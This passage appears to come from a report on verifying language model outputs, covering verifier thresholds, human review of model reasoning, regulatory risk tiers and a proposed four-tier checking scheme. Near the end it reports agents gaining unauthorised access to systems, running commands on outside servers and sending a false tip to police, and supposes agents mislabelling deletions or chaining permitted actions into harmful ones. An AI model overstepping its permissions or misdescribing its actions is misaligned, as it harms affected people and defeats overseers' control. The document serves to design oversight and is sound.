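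Suppose raising the upper threshold to 0.95 would send another 100 correct settlements and 2 wrong ones to adjusters. At 15 dollars per review, catching the two errors would cost 1,530 dollars. By the break-even rule described earlier, the change is worthwhile if the average error costs more than 765 dollars.

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, prove that two thresholds are the best way to use a score if it is calibrated, meaning that 90% of answers scored 0.90 are right. The score also has to be sharp, or often close to 0 or 1. If 98% of settlements are right, a verifier that gives every settlement 0.98 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the insurer choose which ones to review.

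Calibrating scores usually requires some labelled cases. In *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate how well each step of a diagnosis followed clinical guidelines. They combined the ratings and used cases with known diagnoses to convert the total into a probability that the diagnosis was right. Ratings made without the guidelines did not reliably separate right diagnoses from wrong ones. For uncertain cases, the system consults more guidelines and compares the diagnosis with its main alternatives. An insurer could add a similar automatic check between the first verifier and the adjuster. However, the tests covered only three diseases, and insurance policies may not provide such detailed guidance.

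### Methods that limit the error rate

Fixed thresholds can stop working when the claims or the model change. Kiyani and colleagues' method, selective strong verification, adjusts the thresholds during use. The deployer limits the share of wrong answers that the system accepts without a strong check, such as an adjuster's review, and the share of right answers that it rejects without one. Answers that score between the thresholds always get the strong check. The system also runs it on a random sample of the other answers, because otherwise it would never detect the wrong answers it had accepted.

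Whenever a strong check finds a wrong answer, the upper threshold changes by

η·(a − α)/q

Here α is the limit on wrongly accepted answers, η controls how fast the threshold moves, a is 1 if the answer scored above the threshold and 0 otherwise, and q is the chance that an answer in that score range gets a strong check. Suppose the insurer sets α at 20%, η at 0.01 and the spot-check rate at 5%. A wrong settlement that scored above 0.90 would raise the threshold by 0.16, and one that scored in the middle range would lower it by 0.002.

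With these numbers, the method causes a problem when errors are rare. The first wrong settlement that a spot check finds would raise the threshold to 1.06. The insurer would then pay nothing without review until about 30 more wrong settlements had brought the threshold back below 1, which would take about a week and a half. A smaller η would avoid the jump, but the threshold would adapt more slowly.

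The guarantee is also weak in this case. With probability 1 − δ, the share of wrong answers accepted without a strong check is at most α plus

1/(ηN) + 2/(qN) + √(2·log(4/δ)/(qN)) + log(4/δ)/(3qN)

where N is the number of wrong answers so far and q is now the lowest spot-check rate. After about a year, the insurer would have had 1,000 wrong settlements. With δ at 5%, the extra amount would still be 59 percentage points, so the method would guarantee only that the insurer had accepted no more than 79% of them. Reducing the extra amount to 5 points would take more than 70,000 wrong settlements.

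The method does much better in practice than its guarantee suggests, at least where errors are common. In tests on mathematics and small Sudoku puzzles, both error rates settled near their 15% targets. In another test, a model solved 44.2% of the Sudoku puzzles when a strong verifier checked every digit it proposed, which took 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. Using the method with both targets at 1%, the model solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks per puzzle. With the weak verifier alone, it solved 33.6%.

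The limit applies to the average over all answers, so the system can meet it and still miss most errors of one kind. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of claim would help, but each threshold would be based on even fewer errors.

*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends the method to several cheap verifiers. The system learns which one to use based on each verifier's cost and how closely its scores match the strong check. On mathematics problems, the chance of choosing the cheaper of two small models fell from 55% on easy problems to 19% on hard ones.

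With a target of 20%, this system accepted 16% of wrong answers on those problems, while Kiyani and colleagues' method with a single verifier accepted 77% or 58%, depending on the verifier. The system also cost slightly less. The original guarantee probably allows such large overshoots in a test this short. The improvement may not come mainly from choosing between verifiers, because the new system also considered how many of the model's other answers to the same question agreed. On two of the four datasets the strong check was GPT-4o, so the error rates reported there measure disagreement with GPT-4o, which can be wrong. A spot check doesn't stop an answer that the system has already accepted.

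Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, instead limit the share of released answers that fail a fixed check run by a program. Their example is a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail a check of doses, contraindications and cited guidelines. The limit has to hold continuously, because a low average failure rate over the year wouldn't make up for a high rate in the first month.

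Their method tries 15 thresholds on a confidence score and keeps a tally for each, starting at 1. Whenever an answer meets a threshold, the method multiplies that tally by

1 − λ·(v − α)

where v is 1 if the answer fails the check and 0 if it passes, α is the limit and λ is the size of a "bet" that the threshold is safe. With α at 5% and λ at 0.5, a pass multiplies the tally by 1.025 and a failure by 0.525. If answers fail more often than the limit allows, the tally is unlikely ever to become large. A tally of about 490 is enough to certify one of the 15 thresholds with a 5% risk of error, which would take about 250 passes in a row at this bet size. The system then uses the most permissive certified threshold, or releases nothing if there isn't one.

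In tests on eight sets of medical, legal, financial and other questions, the method released between 29% and 72% of answers, and the failure rate never exceeded the limit. But the limit was 20% or 25% on six of the eight, far looser than the hospital's. When Khosravi and Huo reordered the questions to make conditions change, the method stayed within the limit but released nothing in 9 of 16 tests. The paper's claim that the method kept releasing answers in every setting is therefore too strong.

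A deployer that can run the check before releasing an answer should simply block answers that fail. The method is more useful when the check finishes after the answer is released.

| Method | What it limits | What the guarantee assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selective strong verification | Wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected without a strong check | The strong check is always right, and spot checks are random |
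| Choosing among several verifiers | The same two shares, across all the verifiers | The same |
| Conformal selective acting | Released answers that fail a program's check | More confident answers fail less often, the model changes only between answers, and conditions change little within each period |

### Responding to a flag

Stopping after a failed check is the safest response when a delay does little harm. An insurance payment can usually wait a day, but a patient may need treatment now. Bhat and colleagues' interwhen stops only after repeated corrections have failed.

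Redoing the step usually takes less computation than starting again, but the model needs to be told what was wrong. *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites research by Huang and colleagues, who found that models reviewing their own reasoning without outside feedback don't reliably improve their answers and can make them worse. An instruction such as "The report describes a burst pipe, but clause 6 covers storms" is therefore better than "check step 2 again". The verifier should also check the new version, though each retry is another chance for a wrong answer to pass.

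Restarting makes sense when an early mistake affects most of the later steps, as when the model misreads how long the owners were away. It costs more, and someone or something still has to choose among the attempts. In Zou and colleagues' tests, at least one of three full MiniMax runs solved 82.2% of the tasks, but the model choosing among the runs picked a successful one for only 75.9%. With DeepSeek, choosing among three full runs did about as well as SWE-Verifier but cost nearly four times as much.

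Answering with a warning suits small errors that the user can check. The warning should identify the doubtful step and link to the relevant source, because a general statement of confidence may not help. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites earlier work in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's reliability but didn't make their decisions more accurate. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or inconsistent explanations.

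The model can resolve some flags itself, but others need a person. If a program finds that the model depreciated flooring by 20% when the policy specifies 30%, the model can redo the calculation. An adjuster should decide whether a slow leak counts as escaping water, and should also handle any flag that keeps coming back after a retry.

### How well people judge model reasoning

Escalating a failed check to a reviewer helps only if the reviewer finds the error, and reading the model's steps may make the error harder to find. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* reports that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

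Palod and colleagues found a somewhat different pattern when they asked high school graduates to judge answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. Each group had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
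| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In the paper's figures, showing people the full reasoning raised their acceptance of right answers and made no difference for wrong ones, yet the paper concludes that reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are right. Showing people arguments on both sides looks promising, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be chance. Participants' views of whether the reasoning was helpful were a poor guide to its quality. When they called the full reasoning helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 44% of those accepted answers were wrong.

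People are less likely to notice a missing step in a model's reasoning than a contradiction or an invented detail. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people a model's reasoning about moral situations and asked whether it contained an error. Participants flagged 69% of the explanations with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and 39% of those with a missing step. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound ones. A confident tone made them less likely to notice errors, although it didn't change how much they said they trusted the model. Language models that did the same task also found missing steps hardest to detect, so a claims adjuster and a model may both fail to notice that the reasoning left out a policy exclusion.

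Expertise helps reviewers resist a model's errors, but not always enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced group and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and the suggestions were ratings without reasoning. Still, the result is a good reason to have an adjuster decide the disputed point before seeing the model's answer.

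Reviewers shouldn't have to judge whether the written steps produced the answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked people which step in a model's reasoning had influenced a later one, and they were right 29% of the time, when guessing would have been right 25% of the time. An adjuster can do more by comparing the flagged step with the policy and the damage report.

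Layout may also help reviewers. In Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues' *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), 125 people checked solutions to school mathematics problems. They were 73.5% accurate with plain text and 85.6% accurate with an interactive diagram of the steps, which was also slightly faster. But 450 of the 500 solutions in the pool contained an error, so the study is weak evidence about reviewers who see mostly sound work.

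Human mistakes also weaken the guarantees described above, which treat the strong check as always right. In the insurance example, adjusters review eight wrong settlements a week. If all eight were missed exclusions and adjusters caught only 39% of them, the insurer would pay about five. Including the four it paid without review, it would pay nine of the 20 wrong settlements, or 45% instead of 20%. Adjusters with the policy in front of them should do better than Park and colleagues' participants, but the insurer can measure their catch rate by adding a few claims with known errors to their queue each week and holding back any payment on them.

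## Setting risk tiers for the checks

An insurer that uses a model for one kind of claim can design checks for that use alone. A company with fifty uses for a model needs to group its tasks into classes, called risk tiers, so that each new use gets a known minimum of checking without a fresh analysis. Regulators and engineers have graded systems by risk for decades, though mostly systems very different from language models.

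### What existing schemes require

The EU's AI Act grades AI systems mainly by their intended use. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, requires disclosure for some others, such as chatbots, and leaves most of the rest alone. Two lists define the high-risk systems. Annex III covers sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and Annex I covers products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

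According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the first bans have applied since February 2025 and the transparency rules since August 2026. The high-risk rules do not apply until 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mentions delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national supervision.

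High-risk systems will have to log events automatically and come with information that helps deployers interpret their output. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the person overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The most specific checking rule is an outcome check for systems that identify people from biometric data. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

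The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance in January 2025 on AI models that produce evidence for decisions on drugs. The FDA grades a model's risk by how much the decision depends on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of its examples, a company uses a model to decide which trial participants can go home after taking a drug that may cause a life-threatening reaction. If it relies on the model alone, both factors are high, and the company needs stronger evidence that the model is credible for that use.

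Bank supervisors grade models in a similar way. The US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency set the pattern in 2011 with guidance known as SR 11-7. It calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people who are independent enough to force changes. These reviewers examine whether the model's design is sound, monitor its use and compare its predictions with outcomes. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) expects banks to sort models into tiers by materiality and complexity. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that banks and insurers told the PRA they saw no immediate need for AI-specific rules.

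On 19 November 2026 the PRA, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published "effective practices" on AI. These cover cyber risk and aren't binding, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026). The regulators warn that advanced systems can give different results when they repeat an assessment, so firms need to validate the output. They also say human oversight should be "meaningful, risk-based and capable of changing outcomes". The FCA had already published examples of good and poor AI practice in October. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) explains that these examples apply existing rules on consumers, accountability and resilience and add none specific to AI.

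The most demanding of these schemes is the aviation software standard DO-178C, which assigns software a level from A to E according to the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives, and someone other than the developer must verify 30 of them. Level D, where a failure could have minor effects, has 26 objectives, only 2 of which need independent verification, and Level E has no objectives.

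DO-178C also comes closest to a process check. Reviewers compare detailed requirements with general ones, and code with the detailed requirements, so they inspect the intermediate steps of development as well as the finished program. At Level A, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the decision by itself. This resembles changing the depreciation rate to see whether the model's payment changes. But engineers do all this before the software flies, and the code then stays the same on every flight, while a language model writes new reasoning for every claim.

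Industrial control systems follow IEC 61508, which has four safety integrity levels (SILs). A level applies to a safety function, such as closing a valve when a tank is about to overflow, and limits how often that function may fail when needed. The 2010 edition lists AI-based fault correction as "not recommended" for software at levels 2 to 4.

None of these schemes requires anyone to check a language model's reasoning steps case by case. The AI Act requires logs, information and oversight. A person who has to override wrong output may need to read the steps to recognise it, but a company could probably satisfy the Act's wording with an action log, a trained employee and a stop button. The financial and medical guidance focuses on whether a model is fit for its use, and the engineering standards focus on how a system was built and tested. A deployer that wants the model's steps checked has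 to write that requirement itself.

### Two scales that are easy to merge

One scale measures how bad a failure would be, as DO-178C's levels do. The other measures how well the available verifier can prevent it. The L0 to L5 grades described earlier do this by rating what a verifier can guarantee. Yin found that papers on verification use "level" for at least five different things, including the response a verdict triggers and the source of the verifier's standard of truth. The FCA's Mills Review uses another scale, grading AI by the human's role, from operating a tool to overseeing agents, according to TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*.

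The two scales vary independently, as these examples show:

| | Strong verifier | Weak verifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small loss | Converting currencies for a holiday budget | Suggesting a paint colour |
| Large loss | Matching the account number on a large payment to a register | Advising a patient with several illnesses on a new drug |

Merging the scales causes two kinds of mistake. A company may call the drug advice "top tier", add paperwork and meetings, and still have no verifier that catches wrong advice. Or it may move the large payment to a low tier because the account check is reliable. If the register then goes out of date, the check becomes less reliable while the payment is still large, and by then nobody may be testing the check.

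IEC 61508 separates the level of protection a hazard requires from the level a safeguard achieves. Suppose a tank would overflow once every 10 years without protection, and the company can tolerate one overflow every 5,000 years. The safety function, here a valve, may fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, or 0.2%, which falls within SIL 2. The engineers then have to show that their valve reaches that level.

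The same calculation works for a verifier. If e is the share of answers that are wrong and t is the share of wrong answers that the deployer can tolerate after checking, the verifier's miss rate must satisfy

m ≤ t/e

For the insurer that gets 2% of settlements wrong and can accept 0.6%, m can be at most 30%, which corresponds to the 70% catch rate calculated earlier.

The SIL limits show roughly how far current verifiers are from industrial standards. The last column uses the earlier rule that a test with no misses among n known errors supports a miss rate below about 3/n.

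| Level | Failures allowed when the safety function is needed | Known errors a verifier must catch, with no misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | Under 10% | 30 |
| SIL 2 | Under 1% | 300 |
| SIL 3 | Under 0.1% | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | Under 0.01% | 30,000 |

FinVerify, which caught 71% of wrong financial answers, would fall short of SIL 1. The comparison is loose because IEC 61508's numerical limits mainly concern hardware that wears out or breaks at random. The standard controls software faults through development methods instead. A verifier may also miss the same kind of error every time.

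### High stakes without a strong verifier

Suppose a health service uses a model to answer 10,000 medication queries a year, and 2% of the answers are wrong. Some of those 200 wrong answers could kill someone. The best trained verifier in Zheng and colleagues' medical tests caught 76% of faulty steps. If it caught the same share of wrong answers, 48 would still reach patients every year. More elaborate records would reduce that number only if they helped someone find the errors.

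The service could narrow the task by letting the model answer only whether two named drugs interact, and only for pairs in a maintained database. A program would look up each pair and reject any answer that disagreed with the entry. This replaces a weak verifier with a strong one for part of the work, but the model still has to identify the drugs. If it mistook Losec, a stomach medicine, for Lasix, a diuretic, the program would look up the wrong pair. The patient should therefore confirm both names, and questions that depend on kidney function or pregnancy should go to a pharmacist.

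A second option is to leave the decision to a person. At five minutes per query, 10,000 queries would take a pharmacist about 830 hours, roughly half a full-time job. Like the adjuster, the pharmacist should decide before seeing the model's answer. The model can then serve as a second reader, flagging disagreements. In the FDA's terms, this lowers the model's influence on the decision but not the consequence of a wrong decision. The FDA's draft guidance similarly suggests combining a model that isn't credible enough with other evidence, so that less depends on the model.

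If the service can't narrow the task and has no pharmacist available, it shouldn't deploy the model. But callers who get no answer may guess, and may guess wrong more than 2% of the time. That could justify a closely supervised trial, but only if somebody measures how callers fare now. It doesn't justify leaving out a check the service could afford.

### A four-tier scheme

The scheme below was devised for this report and has no legal or industry standing. A task's tier depends only on the possible harm. The verifier's measured performance then determines whether the model may do the task as intended. If it may not, the row on falling short gives the alternative.

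| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm from one error | Under 80 dollars, easy to put right | Up to 5,000 dollars, recoverable | A larger loss, an effect on someone's legal rights, or an injury that heals | Death, permanent injury, or other grave harm that nobody can undo |
| Harm if the error repeats until someone notices | Under 5,000 dollars | Up to 50,000 dollars | More than 50,000 dollars | Any amount |
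| Record | Input, answer and action log | Structured trace with a source for each deciding step, and the log | Self-contained justification with a source for every premise, and the log | As in tier 3, with outside evidence for every precondition and a log the model can't edit |
| Verifier | Simple programs | Programs where possible, a model for the rest | As in tier 2, tested separately on each critical kind of error | A program or independent measurement for every step that could cause the harm |
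| Measured performance | No error above the tier's limits in 300 sampled answers | Catches at least 70% of wrong answers, flags at most 5% of right ones | Misses under 10% of each critical kind of error, flags at most 10% of right answers | Misses under 1% of each critical kind of error |
| Steps checked | All steps in a random sample of answers | Every step that decides the result | Every step | Every step, before anything takes effect |
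| Human role | Reviews the sample and complaints | Handles flagged answers | Approves every result | Approves every answer or action after seeing the evidence without the model's argument |
| If the verifier falls short | Enlarge the sample | Send more answers to people | A person checks every step against its source | Narrow the task, let a person decide, or don't deploy |
| New test | After a new model version | After any event in the table of triggers below | As in tier 2, and every three months | As in tier 3, and the task stops until the test is passed |

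A task belongs in the highest tier that either of the first two rows gives it.

The 80-dollar limit is roughly the break-even loss calculated earlier. Deployers with other costs or error rates should calculate their own limit. The 5,000-dollar and 50,000-dollar limits are judgements about what a medium-sized insurer could repay or absorb without lasting damage. A small firm would need lower limits.

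Tier 1 samples 300 answers because, by the 3/n rule, finding no serious error among 300 supports a serious error rate below about 1%. Whether 1% is low enough is again a judgement. The 70% and 5% in tier 2 are roughly the insurer's pass marks from the earlier validation example. Another deployer should work out its own catch rate from m ≤ t/e and its false alarm rate from the reviewers it has.

The 10% and 1% limits for tiers 3 and 4 come from the upper bounds of SIL 1 and SIL 2. Choosing them was also a judgement, based partly on what a deployer can measure. A test for the 10% limit that allows two misses needs about 60 known errors instead of 30. A limit of 0.1% might be safer for tier 4, but few organisations could collect 3,000 known errors of one kind. Checks by a program are an exception, because a tester can generate thousands of drug pairs and compare the program's results with the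 database. This tests only the lookup, so the model's reading of drug names from patients' messages needs a separate test.

Tier 3 allows more false alarms than tier 2 because a person reads every result anyway and uses the flags mainly to decide where to look. The 10% limit is a guess at how many false flags people will tolerate before they ignore flags altogether. Tier 4 has no limit, but a verifier that flags nearly everything doesn't help the reviewer.

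Tier 1 checks the smallest share of steps because errors there can be corrected, as in the coding tasks where checking under 4% of steps was enough. Tier 2 checks only the steps that decide the result, which limits the false alarms that accumulate over long records. Those steps include any that are required but missing, such as a finding on each policy exclusion.

### Four tasks in the scheme

| Task | Tier | What the verifier can confirm | What is left to people |
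| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small insurance claim | 2 | Cause, clause, listed exclusions and amounts | Flagged claims and disputed readings of the policy |
| Medication query | 4 | Interactions between drugs in a database | Approval of every answer, and all other questions |
| Coding agent with production access | 1 to 4, by action | Test results, a working backup, the scope of a command | Approval of anything that can't be undone |
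| Legal filing | 3 | Whether each cited source exists and contains the quoted words | Whether the sources support the argument, and what is missing |

The kitchen-floor claim is in tier 2 because the payment is $2,700 and the insurer can usually correct a wrong payment. If the verifier catches only 50% of wrong settlements in local tests, the insurer can keep the system and raise the score needed for automatic payment, so that adjusters see more claims.

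Narrowing could save the pharmacist time on the medication queries. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 queries are about drug pairs in the database. The pharmacist would still approve these answers, but comparing the confirmed drug names with the database entry might take 30 seconds instead of five minutes. The total time would fall from about 830 hours to about 380. The pharmacist would still handle the other 4,000 queries, using the model at most as a second reader.

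A coding agent with production access can change the live systems that customers use. Editing a separate copy of the code is tier 1 work, because a developer can discard the copy. Releasing a tested change that the company can reverse within minutes may be tier 2. Deleting customer records or changing who has access to them can be tier 4. Before a deletion, a program should confirm, without relying on what the agent says, that a recent backup exists and that somebody has restored it successfully. The program should then run the command on a copy of the data to see what it affects.

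The tier should reflect what the agent could reach as well as what its instructions allow. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes how internal OpenAI agents gained unauthorised access to systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also reports that Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department. Before a company assigns its agent to tier 1 because the agent wasn't asked to use the customer database, it should make sure that the agent can't find a password for that database.

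A legal filing belongs in tier 3 because it can affect someone's rights and a court may not allow a correction. Since no verifier can guarantee that a legal argument is complete, the lawyer who signs has to look for missing arguments even if every written step has passed. A filing that could decide whether someone goes to prison fits better in tier 4. No verifier available today meets that tier's requirements for legal argument, so the lawyer should decide on the argument first and use the model only to test it.

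The AI Act's classes would have been a poor substitute for these tiers. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not home claims. It covers systems that assist courts and dispute-resolution bodies but not a lawyer's own drafting. A medication system may count as a medical device, depending on its intended purpose. Regulation 2026/1744 excludes systems meant only for efficiency or automation from the definition of a "safety component", so an agent that maintains servers may well fall outside that class even if it could destroy a lot of data. A company still has to meet the requirements of a system's legal class as a minimum, whatever its own tier requires.

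### Events that require a new test

A test result applies to one combination of model, verifier, prompt and kind of work. Existing schemes address this with repeat assessments. SR 11-7 calls on banks to review each model at least once a year, and the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system.

The problem is harder when another company supplies the model. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) takes its figure from a Bank of England and FCA survey. A supplier can change a hosted model without telling its customers, and the tests of citation checkers showed that a verifier's false alarm rate can double within a few months while its name stays the same.

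| Event | What to test again |
| --- | --- |
| New version of the model doing the task | Catch rate and false alarm rate, using errors made by the new version |
| New verifier, verifier prompt or way of dividing steps | The whole test |
| New policy, law, drug database or document format | The rules and kinds of error that depend on it |
| New tool or permission for an agent | The tier first, then the checks it requires |
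| A serious error that got through | That kind of error, with the new case added to the test set |
| An unusual number of flags or missed planted errors | The whole test, after looking for an unannounced change |

The contract with a supplier should require notice of new versions and, if possible, continued access to the old one until the deployer has finished testing. Neither helps with changes that the supplier doesn't recognise as changes, so the deployer also needs its own routine way to detect them.

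The number of flags is the easiest signal to track, but it reveals only some failures. The tier 2 insurer would expect about 63 flags among 1,000 claims a week, 14 true and 49 false. If claims are independent, the count should stay between about 40 and 86 in nearly every week. If the false alarm rate doubled to 10%, the count would rise to about 112, which would be obvious at once. But a drop in the catch rate from 70% to 35% would lower the count only to about 56, which is well within the normal range.

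Planted errors reveal the second failure. Suppose the insurer adds ten claims with known errors every week and blocks payment on them. Over four weeks, a verifier with a 70% catch rate should flag about 28 of the 40, and the chance that it flags fewer than 20 is under 1%. If the catch rate had fallen to 35%, that chance would be about 96%. An alarm that goes off when the verifier flags fewer than 20 would therefore detect the fall within about a month and seldom go off by mistake. The insurer has to keep replacing the planted claims, and should include exclusions and other errors the verifier has missed before.

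### Objections to the scheme

The row on repeated errors is there because small harms add up. A chatbot that tells 200 customers a day the wrong refund rule, at a cost of 20 dollars each, does 4,000 dollars of damage a day. The harm from a single conversation would put the task in tier 1. If someone notices the mistake after a week, the loss is 28,000 dollars and the task belongs in tier 2, but after a month it is 120,000 dollars and the task belongs in tier 3. A company can therefore lower the tier by finding repeated mistakes sooner.

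Checking reasons can find such mistakes much sooner than checking results. For example, the settlement template that cites the storm clause leads to the wrong payment in only 3% of claims. An adjuster who compares payments would have to review about 100 claims for a 95% chance of seeing a wrong payment, while one who reads the cited clause would see the mistake in the first claim.

Totals in dollars still don't show who bears the loss. Losing 20 dollars matters more to some customers than to others, and several small errors may affect the same customers. The FCA's October guidance emphasizes vulnerable customers, according to LawFuel. A deployer could measure error rates separately for such groups, where the law lets it collect the data, and set the tier based on the worst-affected group.

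Another objection is that tiers encourage box-ticking. A team that wants to launch a product has a reason to estimate the loss at 79 dollars, just low enough for lighter checks, and a reviewer with 60 claims to review in a morning has a reason to approve them all. The paperwork can look perfect in both cases. Yin notes that an organisation can have mature processes and still depend on a model's judgement of itself.

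The objection is right about forms, so the scheme relies on measured results wherever it can. Someone outside the team that wants to launch should set the tier, on the same principle as "effective challenge" in banking. When an estimate is close to a limit, the higher tier is safer because the error rate behind the estimate is usually uncertain. Under the November practices, boards should also seek assurance that controls will work during an incident, not only that they are well designed. For human review, planted claims like those described earlier can provide that assurance. If an adjuster has approved 500 claims in a row, including all ten with planted errors, the review isn't meeting the regulators' test of being able to change outcomes. The approvals alone wouldn't show this, because all 500 settlements could have been sound.

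Agents are the most difficult case for any scheme that grades whole tasks, because one task can pass through several tiers. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA is likewise most concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and start to move money, arrange borrowing or invest. Some products may need authorisation only once they start doing these things.

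Grading each action deals with much of the problem if the software around the agent assigns the tier, because an agent that grades its own actions could call a deletion a clean-up. The software can keep a list of tools and permissions with a tier for each, and treat anything unlisted as tier 4 until somebody grades it.

A tier 4 action, such as deleting an "unused" database, may depend on a log file that the agent misread an hour earlier in a tier 1 step. As with payments, the check has to cover such earlier steps, which is possible only if the software recorded them in enough detail. From the start of a task, the software should therefore keep records at the standard of the highest tier the agent could reach, even though most steps will need only light checking.

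Harmless actions can also combine into a harmful one. An agent can make 100 payments of 79 dollars, each within tier 1, and spend 7,900 dollars. A limit on total spending per task and per day would stop that. Combinations that involve information are harder to limit. Reading a customer's record and posting in a public support thread may both be routine, but the agent could copy the record into the thread. A rule can require approval for any public post after the agent has opened personal data, but it would cause many false alarms. Nobody can list every harmful combination in advance, so if a company gives one agent many permissions, some harmful sequences will probably get past a scheme that grades actions one by one. Splitting the work between agents with fewer permissions each would reduce the number of combinations, as long as the agents can't pass the data to one another.
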